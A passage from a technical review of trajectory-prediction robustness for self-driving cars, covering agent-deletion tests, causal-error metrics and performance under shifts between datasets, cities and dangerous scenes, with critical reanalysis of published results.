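With all non-causal agents deleted, the mean minADE_6 of MultiPath++ rose from 0.376 to 0.395 m, or about 5 per cent. Individual scenes changed much more. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the change over the S test scenes, ignoring its sign:

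(1/S) · Σᵢ |minADE_6 after deletion in scene i − minADE_6 before deletion in scene i|

This gave 0.141 m, which is 37.5 per cent of the original error. Deletion improved the forecast in 43.0 per cent of scenes, so this figure is not a 37.5 per cent increase in error. If deletion worsened the forecast in all the other scenes, the two averages imply that the typical gain and the typical loss were each about 0.14 m, and that they nearly cancel in the mean.

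In most scenes, the change was no more than 0.1 m, which a planner could ignore. In a few it was more than 1 m, and in some it was up to 8 m.

The next table gives the mean absolute change in minADE_6 for MultiPath++ and two models based on attention, a mechanism by which a network computes a weight for each part of its input.

| Model | Original minADE_6 | All non-causal agents deleted | Equal number of non-causal agents deleted | All causal agents deleted |
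|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.141 m | 0.062 m | 0.153 m |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.067 m | 0.023 m | 0.068 m |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.101 m | 0.042 m | 0.122 m |

Deleting every irrelevant agent changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting every relevant one, mainly because there are many more irrelevant agents. For equal numbers of agents, deleting relevant ones had 2.5 to 3 times as much effect. The models therefore respond more to relevant agents than to irrelevant ones, but the difference is far smaller than the definition requires.

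The full deletion also removes about 87 per cent of the road users from an average scene, and the models may have seen few streets so empty in training. Roelofs and colleagues offer this as one explanation, alongside overfitting to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Both explanations fit their finding that more training data helped. For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all agents, the mean absolute change fell from 0.448 m with a tenth of the training data to 0.226 m with all of it. *ControlledShifts* (2026) later used the same labels to hold out the scenes with the most irrelevant agents for testing.

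### Comparing the two forecasts directly

The change in minADE_6 depends on the one path the vehicle happened to take. If deletion alters only the other five predicted paths, the score doesn't move. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no ground truth. They draw the six paths from each forecast on a grid of half-metre squares and calculate

overlap = (squares that both forecasts cover) / (squares that at least one forecast covers)

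An overlap of 1 means that the paths cover the same squares, and 0 means that they share none. For example, if a single straight path shrinks from 30 m to 15 m, it covers 30 squares instead of 60, and the overlap is 0.5. By this measure too, deleting a few non-causal agents changed the models' predictions least, and deleting all non-causal or all causal agents changed them much more.

The overlap does not account for speed or probability. A car that travels 15 m at a steady speed and one that brakes to a halt over the same 15 m have an overlap of 1, even though they are in different places for most of the forecast.

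Deleting *causal* agents improved MultiPath++'s minADE_6 in 42.7 per cent of scenes, almost the same share as for non-causal ones. This surprised Roelofs and colleagues, because a forecast should get worse when the model has no data on the car that the driver is reacting to. Some of the agents labelled causal probably had little influence, since the threshold for that label was low. The target's past motion may also already show its reaction, for instance because it has begun to slow down. Chance must explain part of the result as well, as with the damaged inputs that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested. Deleting stationary agents improved 51.0 per cent of scenes, about the share expected by chance.

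### A predictor that ignores everyone

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road just after the latest measurement of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The driver brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 2.5 seconds. The pedestrian's earlier track shows them walking towards the kerb, so a model that uses other agents' tracks could anticipate the braking, but the constant-velocity formula cannot.

| Seconds ahead | Recorded position | Constant-velocity forecast | Error |
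|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 12 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| 3 | 12.5 m | 30 m | 17.5 m |

The forecast stays at 30 m whether a tester deletes the pedestrian or every parked car and passer-by. The formula's mean absolute change is zero and its overlap is 1, so it gets a perfect score for ignoring irrelevant agents even though it predicts that the car will drive through the pedestrian.

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Curb Your Attention* that a model that pays no attention to other agents would be 100 per cent robust on the deletion test, a result they call "not favorable". Wayformer may illustrate a mild form of this problem. In a further comparison of forecasts before and after deletion, its forecasts changed the least of all the models', both when non-causal agents were deleted and when causal agents were. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that Wayformer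 is less sensitive to agents in general.

A useful definition therefore needs a second requirement: where removing an agent would change the true path, the forecast should change too, and by about as much. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, measure both requirements with one formula. They define the causal effect E of an agent as the average distance between the target's true paths with and without that agent. The predicted effect Ê is the same distance between the two forecasts. The causal error is

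|Ê − E|

For the pedestrian, the true paths are 2, 8 and 17.5 m apart at the three time steps, so E is about 9.2 m. The constant-velocity formula predicts no effect, so its causal error is also about 9.2 m. For an irrelevant parked car, the true and predicted effects are both zero, so the error is zero.

The formula compares only the sizes of the two effects, so a model would also have a causal error of zero if it predicted that the car would stop when the pedestrian was absent and drive on when the pedestrian was there. Testers still need an ordinary accuracy score to catch such a model.

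### Underestimating the agents that matter

Calculating E requires both versions of the scene, so Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians who avoid collisions and ran each scene again without one of them. They distinguished direct influence from indirect influence, which passes through a third pedestrian while the target never sees the first. Their six models had these causal errors:

| Removed pedestrian | Lowest error | Highest error |
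|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | 0.024 m | 0.049 m |
| Direct influence | 0.330 m | 0.723 m |
| Indirect influence | 0.354 m | 0.724 m |

Rahimi and colleagues read this as a counterargument to *Causal Agents*. In their view, models already ignore irrelevant agents fairly well and mainly fail by underestimating the effect of relevant ones, especially indirect ones. But the comparison of error sizes overstates how well the models ignore irrelevant agents. Rahimi and colleagues counted a pedestrian as non-causal only if the true effect was below 0.02 m, so a model that ignored everybody would have had an error below 0.02 m in the first row, lower than any of the six models.

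The model with the best ordinary accuracy, an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.237 m, had the largest errors for both kinds of relevant pedestrian. The model that responded best to relevant pedestrians had the largest error for irrelevant ones. Ranking the models on either requirement alone would therefore have favoured one that did poorly on the other. But the pedestrians were simulated with a fixed field of view, and drivers on a marked road may be harder or easier to predict.

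Rahimi and colleagues then trained a model so that the more a pedestrian's removal alters the target's path, the more it alters the model's internal summary of the scene. This reduced the causal errors. When they combined this training in simulation with real pedestrian recordings, ADE on the recordings fell from 0.517 to 0.494 m. Training that only deleted non-causal agents reached 0.508 m. The improvement is small, but it suggests that learning how much each agent matters is more useful than learning which ones to ignore.

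### Deleted from the street or missed by the sensors

Deleting an agent from the input can represent two situations that require different forecasts, even though the edited input is identical. If the pedestrian was never there, the car drives on and the right forecast is 30 m. If the perception software missed a pedestrian who was there, as in the tests by Carrasco Limeros and colleagues, the driver still brakes and the right forecast is 12.5 m.

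Deleting a road user from a predictor's input can represent either a scene without that road user or a scene in which the sensors missed it. The distinction doesn't matter for non-causal agents, because the true path is the same in both cases. For causal agents, it determines whether the predictor should change its forecast. Suppose that a perfect predictor forecasts 12.5 m of travel with a pedestrian in the input and 30 m without. A tester who compares both forecasts with the recording will report that deletion raised the error from 0 to 17.5 m. If the deletion represents a scene without the pedestrian, the predictor was right to change its forecast. If it represents a sensor miss, the new forecast is a dangerous failure, though one that no predictor could entirely avoid.

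Some researchers delete agents to find out who reacts to whom. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) proposes removing the self-driving vehicle from the scene and estimating how strongly it interacts with another agent from the change in that agent's forecast. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) includes a similar deletion among its methods. Both treat a changed forecast as evidence of interaction, but the change shows only what the model has learned. If the model reacts to irrelevant cars, the estimate will count them as interacting.

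### Pedestrians, queues and parked cars

Suppose two pedestrians cross together, and either one alone would make the car stop. Removing only one doesn't change the car's path, so both are non-causal by the single-agent definition. A test that removes all non-causal agents would then remove both, and the car would drive on to 30 m instead of stopping at 12.5 m. Roelofs and colleagues raise this case as an objection to computer methods that remove one agent at a time. Human annotators would probably mark both pedestrians as causal. The formula with a set A also handles the case correctly, because removing the pair changes the true path even though removing either one does not. Relevance therefore depends on the group of agents, although the labels are assigned to each agent separately.

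The problem also arises beyond pairs of pedestrians. In simulations by Rahimi and colleagues, removing more than two neighbours together often changed the target's path, even though each neighbour was irrelevant on its own. They say that deleting neighbours as a group can exaggerate a model's robustness. It can also understate robustness, because it penalises a model that correctly changes its forecast.

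Chains of braking vehicles cause a different problem. If the self-driving vehicle is following a queue of five cars, the labelling policy expects annotators to mark only the car directly in front as causal. Suppose the first car brakes now and each driver reacts one second after the one ahead. The self-driving vehicle will brake in five seconds, but a predictor that uses only the car directly in front gets one second's warning. If the test deletes the first four cars as non-causal, a predictor that correctly used them to forecast the braking will change its forecast and look less robust than one that ignored them.

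Parked cars show where the road runs, even though they rarely cause a driver to follow a bend. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models infer the road's course from these cars instead of from the map. Deleting all non-causal agents from one scene made some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turn right in the middle of a straight road. This is plainly a fault when the input includes a correct map. But if the map is missing or out of date, parked cars may be the best evidence available, and a model trained to ignore them could not use it.

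An agent can help predict the target's motion without being a cause of it. Suppose a car in the next lane brakes for a red light that is missing from the predictor's input. Its braking is good evidence that the target will brake too, even though the target would still brake if that car were removed.

### Training models to select agents

The simplest remedy is to delete agents at random during training. Roelofs and colleagues tried this on the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all agents. Deleting only stationary background agents reduced the mean absolute change from 0.226 to 0.183 m and the original minADE_6 from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Deleting background agents whether or not they were stationary reduced the change less, to 0.209 m, and raised the error to 0.948 m. This may be because some of the deleted agents were relevant, so the training data included drivers braking for agents that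 had been removed.

Ahmadi and colleagues instead built a model called CRiTIC, which estimates whether one agent influences the other in every pair and links those where it does. It then suppresses information from agents it classifies as irrelevant. A penalty on the number of links discourages the model from treating every agent as relevant. The table compares CRiTIC with MTR, the model it is based on.

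| Model | Original minADE_6 | After deletion of non-causal agents | Mean absolute change | Relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

CRiTIC more than halved the relative change, but MTR remained more accurate even after the deletion. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which is true of the benchmark's main score in their tests but less true of minADE_6, which was 15 per cent higher in the last row. They did not measure the response to deleted causal agents, but they did compare CRiTIC's chosen links with the human labels, which at least penalises a model for choosing no agents. The comparison is imperfect because CRiTIC searches for agents whose past helps to predict the target's future.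 The car braking at the red light meets that standard, but an annotator following the instructions would leave it out.

Not all "causal" methods are designed for this kind of robustness. *Beyond Patterns* (2025), for example, recommends causal inference to protect against sensor noise, missing data and abnormal driving.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) examines which agents help a model. It uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all the orders in which agents could join the scene. Shapley values handle the two pedestrians well. Whichever joins first shortens the car's path by 17.5 m and the other adds nothing, so each receives 8.75 m. The paper applies the method to the accuracy of the forecast instead of the true path.

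QEANet's minADE_10 on nuScenes was 1.116 m with no neighbours, 1.053 m with all of them and 0.961 m with only the helpful ones. Jost and colleagues conclude that many agents make predictions worse. They used the ground truth to pick the helpful agents in each scene, so some of the improvement must come from hindsight. For MTR on the Waymo data, the same selection reduced minADE only from 0.700 to 0.695 m, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the model.

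Their comparison of training runs is stronger evidence. They trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points, and the five versions agreed about as often as expected by chance on which agents were helpful. If a model had learned real relationships between road users, those relationships should not depend on the starting point.

Jost and colleagues then added a component that limits how much information a model uses from neighbouring agents. They tested removing both relevant and irrelevant agents, and the next table gives the mean absolute change in minADE relative to the original error.

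| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| MTR with limited information | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| EDA with limited information | 65.6% | 14.8% |

They treat a lower value as better in both columns. That makes sense if the deleted agents are present but the sensors have missed them. If the agents were never there, a lower value in the first column may mean that the model has become less responsive to traffic that matters. The ratio between the columns hardly changed, going from 4.9 to 5.0 for MTR and from 4.3 to 4.4 for EDA. The component therefore seems to have made the models less sensitive to all agents, with little improvement in how selectively they respond. Jost and colleagues also say that it does not help a model tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

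### Traffic that has to react

Failure to respond matters even more in learned traffic simulators, which developers use to train driving software. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of running a simulator called TrafficBots V1.5. The simulator first controlled every vehicle, then controlled all except the self-driving vehicle, which followed its recorded path. In one scene, the recorded vehicle stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the simulator controlled both vehicles, the front one went through the junction without slowing, so the car behind never had to respond to a stopped vehicle.

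Fixing the self-driving vehicle's path changed a realism score for the surrounding traffic by an average of 0.025 for agents in the standard evaluation and 0.042 for agents labelled causal in *Causal Agents*, which is 68 per cent more. The labels identify agents that influence the vehicle, but this test needs agents that the vehicle influences. Schofield and colleagues argue that influence usually runs both ways. The collision in their example is probably an exception, because a driver who stops at a light seldom does so because of the car behind, and an annotator could reasonably have left that car unlabelled.

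## Performance on unfamiliar roads, places and behaviour

The tests described so far all alter a recorded scene. A predictor can also fail on an unaltered scene because the roads or drivers differ from those in its training data. It is robust to distribution shift if it stays accurate on such scenes.

Write P for the population of scenes that the training data come from, Q for the population in which the predictor is used, and f_P for a predictor trained on P. Its in-distribution and out-of-distribution errors are

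R_P(f_P) = E_P[D(f_P(X), Y)]

R_Q(f_P) = E_Q[D(f_P(X), Y)]

where E_P and E_Q are means over the two populations. Researchers usually report how much the error grows from P to Q, in metres or per cent.

The error can grow even if nothing is unfamiliar. The constant-velocity formula has no training data, so no town counts as more familiar than another. Suppose that in one town nine cars in ten keep a steady speed and the tenth brakes as in the recurring example, where the three-second forecast is 9 m off. The mean FDE is 0.9 m. In a second town four cars in ten brake this way, and the mean FDE is four times as large, at 3.6 m, only because the second town is harder to predict.

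To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, a tester can keep the test scenes fixed and change the training data. The transfer penalty is the extra error that comes from having trained in the wrong place:

R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)

This penalty is zero for the constant-velocity formula. Few studies report it, but several publish the numbers needed to calculate it, and it sometimes leads to a different conclusion than the growth in error does.

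### Different scenes and different rules

A population of scenes can change in two ways, because

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes what road users do next, given that input. Wang and colleagues expect self-driving cars to meet unfamiliar road geometries, varying traffic densities, shifting driving norms and new regulations. Differences in road geometry and traffic density change P(X), while new norms and regulations mostly change P(Y | X).

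If only the input distribution P(X) changes, one predictor can be right in both places. A model trained on straight roads may do badly at roundabouts, but it could learn roundabouts from more examples without having to unlearn anything about straight roads.

A change in P(Y | X) is harder to deal with. Suppose a car approaches an unmarked junction at 10 m/s while another car approaches from its right. In one country drivers must give way to the right, so the driver brakes and stops after 12.5 m. In another the driver has priority and travels 30 m in three seconds. The tracks observed so far and the map are identical, so a model that uses only these makes the same forecast in both countries. If it predicts a single trajectory, its final errors in the two countries add up to at least 17.5 m, or 8.75 m in each if it predicts the midpoint.

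A multimodal prediction can include both paths, which brings minFDE_2 to zero in both countries. But the same probabilities cannot be right in both. If the model gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent, which suits the first country, a planner in the second might pull out in front of a car that will not stop.

The predictor therefore needs a cue, such as a country code, a priority sign on the map or the earlier behaviour of other cars at the junction. Once the input contains the cue, the two scenes have different X, and the change of rules becomes only a change in which scenes occur. The cue also has to vary in the training data, because a model trained in one country always receives the same country code and cannot learn what a different one means.

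### Three ways to build a test

To test a model on unfamiliar scenes, researchers can take scenes from another dataset, withhold a category of scenes from training and test on it, or train normally and measure performance on one part of the ordinary test set. Each method changes something besides how familiar the scenes are.

| Test scenes | What is unfamiliar | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
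| Another dataset | Its roads and drivers | Sampling rate, length of history, map format, labelling, choice of target, difficulty |
| A withheld category | The category | Difficulty, and the mix of scenes left for training |
| A slice of the ordinary test set | Possibly nothing, though the slice may be rare in training | Difficulty |

Differences in how datasets are recorded can easily be mistaken for differences in traffic. The nuScenes dataset gives positions twice a second, whereas Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset give them ten times a second. The 0.2 m position noise that gave the constant-velocity forecast a standard deviation of 8.6 m at ten positions a second would give it only 1.8 m at two, even on the same road with the same drivers. The datasets' maps also differ. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*,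 notes that Argoverse 2 describes a straight lane only by its start and end points, while Waymo places points along its whole length.

Different datasets can also cover the same cities. Both nuScenes and nuPlan contain scenes from Boston and Singapore, so *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan for training.

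Withholding a category of scenes from training keeps the sensors and the map format the same. But testers tend to withhold the scenes they worry about, which are usually harder as well as unfamiliar.

A slice requires no retraining. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, a framework that converts several datasets to one format, sorted test results by the shape of the target's path. Their main score is the Brier-minFDE,

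Brier-minFDE = minFDE_6 + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gave to the best path. MTR, trained and tested on nuScenes, scored 2.58 on straight paths and 8.13 on U-turns to the right. U-turns were very rare in the training data, but they may also be hard to predict however many examples a model has seen, and the slice cannot separate the two reasons.

Slices of this kind also depend on what the driver did after the forecast began. Feng and colleagues grade scenes by "Kalman difficulty", the final error of a linear Kalman filter that extrapolates the past motion. A constant-velocity predictor will nearly always do badly on the hard slice, because it contains only scenes where simple extrapolation failed.

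### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo

The most careful comparison of two large datasets is by Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*. They trained models on Argoverse 2, tested them on Waymo, and first made the two tasks as similar as they could:

- Every model received five seconds of history. Waymo normally provides 1.1 seconds, so part of its recorded future became history.
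- They scored the next 4.1 seconds, which was all that remained of Waymo's 9.1-second scenes.
- The map contained only lane centrelines and crosswalks.
- Each scene had one target, observed throughout and never the recording vehicle.

This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2, with 24,988 test scenes from Argoverse 2 and 42,465 from Waymo.

Yao and colleagues compared their model, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), with two much larger ones, QCNet and Forecast-MAE. Those two take tracks and lanes as lists of points, while EP describes each track and lane by a polynomial curve, so a five-second history takes 12 numbers instead of 100 coordinates. This representation builds in the strong assumption that road users move smoothly, since a low-degree polynomial cannot follow a track that jitters.

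EP has two main versions. EP-F concentrates on the target, as Forecast-MAE does, and learns to predict a single path for each of the other agents. EP-Q, like QCNet, predicts several paths for every agent and gives all agents equal weight in training. The table gives minFDE_6.

| Model | Parameters | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 m | 1.02 m | 45% |
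| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.79 m | 1.54 m | 94% |
| EP-F | 0.35 million | 0.87 m | 1.38 m | 59% |
| EP-Q | 0.33 million | 0.92 m | 1.15 m | 25% |

EP-Q had the largest error on Argoverse 2, but its error grew the least on the unfamiliar Waymo data. QCNet was still more accurate on Waymo when each model could predict six paths. With a single path, EP-Q was more accurate. Its minADE_1 fell slightly, from 1.16 m on Argoverse 2 to 1.14 m on Waymo, while QCNet's rose from 0.90 to 1.32 m.

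Yao and colleagues shrank the other two models to about EP's size, and their errors still grew more than EP's, so its small number of parameters does not explain its advantage. Learning from every agent seems to have helped. When QCNet learned only from the designated targets, its minFDE_1 grew by 72 per cent instead of 46. Target selection differs between datasets, and a model that learns from every agent may depend less on it.

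Adding mirrored copies of the scenes, another common way of expanding the training data, lowered EP-F's minFDE_1 on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 to 2.50 m but raised it on Waymo from 3.45 to 3.53 m. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which neither dataset should contain, since both come from American cities.

Part of EP's advantage may also come from its polynomials tolerating differences in how maps are supplied, rather than differences in traffic. A straight lane gives the same curve whether the dataset supplies two points or fifty, and the harmonised protocol did not equalise the spacing of lane points. This tolerance would still be useful to a developer, but it is a narrower property. *RetroMotion* (2025) builds in smoothness in another way, by reconstructing 80 future positions from 16 coefficients, and reports good generalisation from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

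### The same test in reverse

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, swapped the datasets. They trained on 472,235 scenes from Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, expecting the larger training set to make every model more robust. These were the values of minFDE_6:

| Model | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 m | 1.21 m | 74% |
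| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 m | 1.37 m | 65% |
| EP-F | 0.83 m | 1.33 m | 62% |
| EP-Q | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 49% |

The errors of QCNet and EP-Q grew much more than in the original direction. The difference was largest for EP-Q's minADE_1, which had fallen by 2 per cent on unfamiliar data in the original direction but rose by 78 per cent in the reverse. EP-Q still had the lowest error on Argoverse 2, though its minADE_1 was only a centimetre or two lower than QCNet's. Forecast-MAE's minFDE_6, however, grew less than in the original direction.

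Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations but could not isolate either. One is that the harmonised Waymo task is too easy. Waymo's makers selected scenes with challenging behaviour, and when a model receives five seconds of history instead of 1.1, some of that behaviour is over before the forecast begins. To check this, Yao and colleagues divided the distance each agent moved along its heading by the distance that constant velocity would predict. For the braking car in the recurring example, the result is 21/30 = 0.7, and for a steady car it is 1. These values, and the matching sideways ones, varied more with the short history, so the longer history did make the task easier. However, they made this comparison only within Waymo, not on Argoverse 2.

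Their other explanation is noise. Argoverse 2 has noisier tracks than Waymo, so a model trained on Waymo has had less practice with noise.

If Argoverse 2 is harder, the growth in error overstates the failure to generalise. The next table therefore uses the published errors to compare models on a fixed test set. It gives the transfer penalty, which is the percentage by which the minFDE_6 of a model trained on another dataset exceeds that of the same model trained on the dataset used for testing.

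| Model | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 46% | 73% |
| Forecast-MAE | 85% | 73% |
| EP-F | 67% | 54% |
| EP-Q | 43% | 30% |

The reversal disappears for three of the four models. They lost less accuracy when trained on the larger Waymo set and tested on Argoverse 2 than when trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. For EP-Q's minADE_1, the change from −2 to +78 per cent becomes a penalty of 39 per cent on Waymo and 26 per cent on Argoverse 2.

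QCNet is the exception, but Yao and colleagues had to limit it to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest the recording vehicle, because Waymo's denser maps exhausted the available memory. Those may not be the ones nearest the target. The comparison also slightly favours Waymo as training data, because the models trained on Argoverse 2 had learned to predict six seconds, while those trained on Waymo had learned to predict only the 4.1 seconds that were scored. Even so, the 2025 results are weak evidence that a larger dataset can make models less robust, because they may mostly reflect a harder test.

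### Three cities in one dataset

Comparing cities within one dataset avoids most differences in format and labelling. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, AutoBot, on 10,000 samples from one city in nuPlan and tested it in all three, with these Brier-minFDE scores:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
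| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In each city, the model trained there did best. Singapore's model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left. That is plausible for its score of 4.9 in Pittsburgh, but the Boston model already scored 4.1 there, although both cities drive on the right. The Boston model's penalty was also larger in Pittsburgh (71 per cent) than in Singapore (62 per cent), where it had to deal with traffic on the left.

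Left-hand traffic may be a mild case because the input in *UniTraj* includes the direction of each lane, which shows which side of the road traffic uses. But that side never varies in data from Singapore, so training only on that data does not require a model to use this information.

The penalty for changing city also depends on the direction of the change. Moving from Pittsburgh to Boston raised the score from 2.2 to 2.7, while moving from Boston to Pittsburgh raised it from 2.4 to 4.1. A claim of robustness to a change of city is therefore incomplete without the direction.

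### Larger and more varied training data

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets and on the three datasets combined. Every model received two seconds of history and lane points spaced half a metre apart, and predicted the next six seconds. The table gives the Brier-minFDE of MTR, the largest model, which has 60 million parameters.

| Training data | Trajectories | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
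|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

All three models performed best on the other datasets when they were trained on Waymo. This fits the transfer penalties calculated above better than the idea that training on Waymo makes models fragile. The measured drop in performance again depends on the reference. On nuScenes, the model trained on Waymo did 46 per cent worse than it did on Waymo, but only 8 per cent worse than the model trained on nuScenes.

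Waymo is by far the largest dataset, but its size does not fully explain its lead. When Feng and colleagues cut each training set to 30,000 samples and repeated the test with AutoBot, Waymo still came first and nuScenes last. Waymo has about twice the share of turns, and about 24 per cent of its samples fall into the easiest band of Kalman difficulty, compared with 42 per cent for nuScenes and 46 per cent for Argoverse 2.

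Training on the full Waymo set instead of 30,000 samples also improved AutoBot's score, from 4.42 to 3.73 on nuScenes (16 per cent) and from 4.04 to 3.23 on Argoverse 2 (20 per cent). These gains are small for sixty times the data, and AutoBot still did worse on each dataset than when it had trained on that dataset.

Training MTR on all three datasets together gave its best results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 and put it first on the nuScenes leaderboard. The largest gains were on rare manoeuvres. On nuScenes, the score (lower is better) fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, while predictions for stationary cars became slightly worse. But the combined training set included data from every test dataset, so the experiment shows only that more data improves accuracy on datasets the model was trained on. Showing that combining datasets helps with unfamiliar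 traffic would require training on two datasets and testing on the third.

Work published in 2026 suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on how closely its training data resembles the test data. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets and measured how similar the datasets' summaries were. This similarity correlated strongly with how well models trained on one dataset performed on another. *DeepUrban* (2026), which presents a dataset filmed from the air, reports that adding scenes from one Munich location to the nuScenes training data reduced displacement errors by up to 44 per cent. It also reports that data from an area helps most with predictions in that area, such as American scenes for American tests.

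Large performance gaps also remain on new kinds of traffic. *HetroD* (2026) tested MTR and Wayformer on drone recordings of mixed traffic and found that both did much worse when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Larger datasets reduce the problem, mainly by making fewer places unfamiliar. A developer entering a new city would probably gain more from a modest amount of local data than from another million scenes from elsewhere.

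### Withholding dangerous scenes

Recorded traffic contains few near-accidents, so results on an ordinary test set show little about how well a model predicts them. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for danger and kept the most dangerous fifth out of training. The score uses quantities such as acceleration and time to collision. It also includes what would have happened if a driver had been distracted, which they simulated by moving each agent along its lane at constant speed while the others followed their recorded paths. A scene in which a driver braked just in time therefore counts as dangerous even though there was no collision.

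MTR gave these results:

| Test | ADE | FDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, less dangerous scenes | 0.72 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 |
| Withheld, most dangerous scenes | 0.74 m | 1.59 m | 0.100 |

The collision rate is the average number of other agents whose recorded paths a predicted path runs into. MTR's collision rate more than doubled while its distance errors hardly changed, so it was robust when measured by distance but not when measured by collisions.

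It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the collisions. Collisions in the recorded tracks rose even more steeply, from 0.005 in the familiar scenes to 0.017 in the withheld ones. The same half-metre error is more likely to result in a collision when road users pass close to one another.

A second model, trained on a random selection of scenes that included dangerous ones, had a collision rate of 0.061 on a random test set. The model trained without dangerous scenes had an overall rate of 0.055, calculated by weighting its two rates in the table by the number of scenes. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, this model should have had the higher overall rate. The comparison therefore suggests that the withheld scenes are mainly harder to predict in themselves, rather than hard because the model had not seen similar ones. It is only a rough comparison, because the rates are averages over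 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, whose proportions may differ between the test sets.

Stoler and colleagues then gave dangerous agents more weight in training, supplied the danger score as an input, and rewarded the model for favouring paths without collisions. These changes cut MTR's collision rate on the withheld scenes from 0.100 to 0.086 but raised its ADE from 0.74 to 0.89 m. That may be a good trade-off for a planner, though predictions on the familiar scenes also became less accurate.

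### New combinations of familiar elements

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tested whether predictors can handle new combinations of familiar conditions, as a driver used to icy roads and to roundabouts can usually handle an icy roundabout. It described each target agent by an "ego" context, covering its own motion, lane and nearby signs, and a "social" context, covering the positions and speeds of the agents around it. Both contexts used only the history, to keep information about the future out of the categories. An algorithm then sorted about 500,000 Waymo trajectories into 11 ego and 11 social contexts for each type of agent.

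In the closed-world test, the model has seen both contexts in training but never together, while in the open-world test at least one of them is new. Stoler and colleagues withheld the contexts with the highest Kalman difficulty, and both test sets were about 20 per cent more difficult than the familiar scenes. They also averaged the scores over bands of difficulty so that easy cases would not dominate the results.

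Across three metrics, the error of a reduced version of MTR grew by an average of 5.0 per cent in the closed-world test and 14.7 per cent in the open-world test. Its minFDE_6 rose from 4.63 to 4.99 m in the first and from 4.33 to 5.15 m in the second. Since difficulty rose equally in both tests, Stoler and colleagues attribute the larger increase in the open-world test to the new contexts.

That is probably partly right, but the errors on unfamiliar scenes were close, at 4.99 and 5.15 m. About two thirds of the extra growth in metres comes from the lower error on familiar scenes, 4.33 m. The closed-world training set regains half of the combinations it would otherwise lose, and many of these are hard, so its familiar scenes are a harder baseline.

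Stoler and colleagues also tried to improve MTR. They added a set of small modules, which the network mixes according to the two contexts, and trained the network to estimate how difficult each case would be. They report that the gaps fell to 2.8 and 11.5 per cent, but these figures compare the improved model's error on unfamiliar scenes with the original model's error on familiar ones. Relative to its own error on familiar scenes, the improved model's error grew by about 7 per cent in the closed-world test, more than the original's 5 per cent, and by about 13 per cent in the open-world test.

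The improved model had a lower minFDE_6 on unfamiliar combinations, 4.84 m instead of 4.99 m, but it had improved even more on familiar ones. Its error therefore grew more from familiar to unfamiliar combinations, which makes it less robust by that measure, even though it is the better choice for use on the road.

### Where the unfamiliar begins

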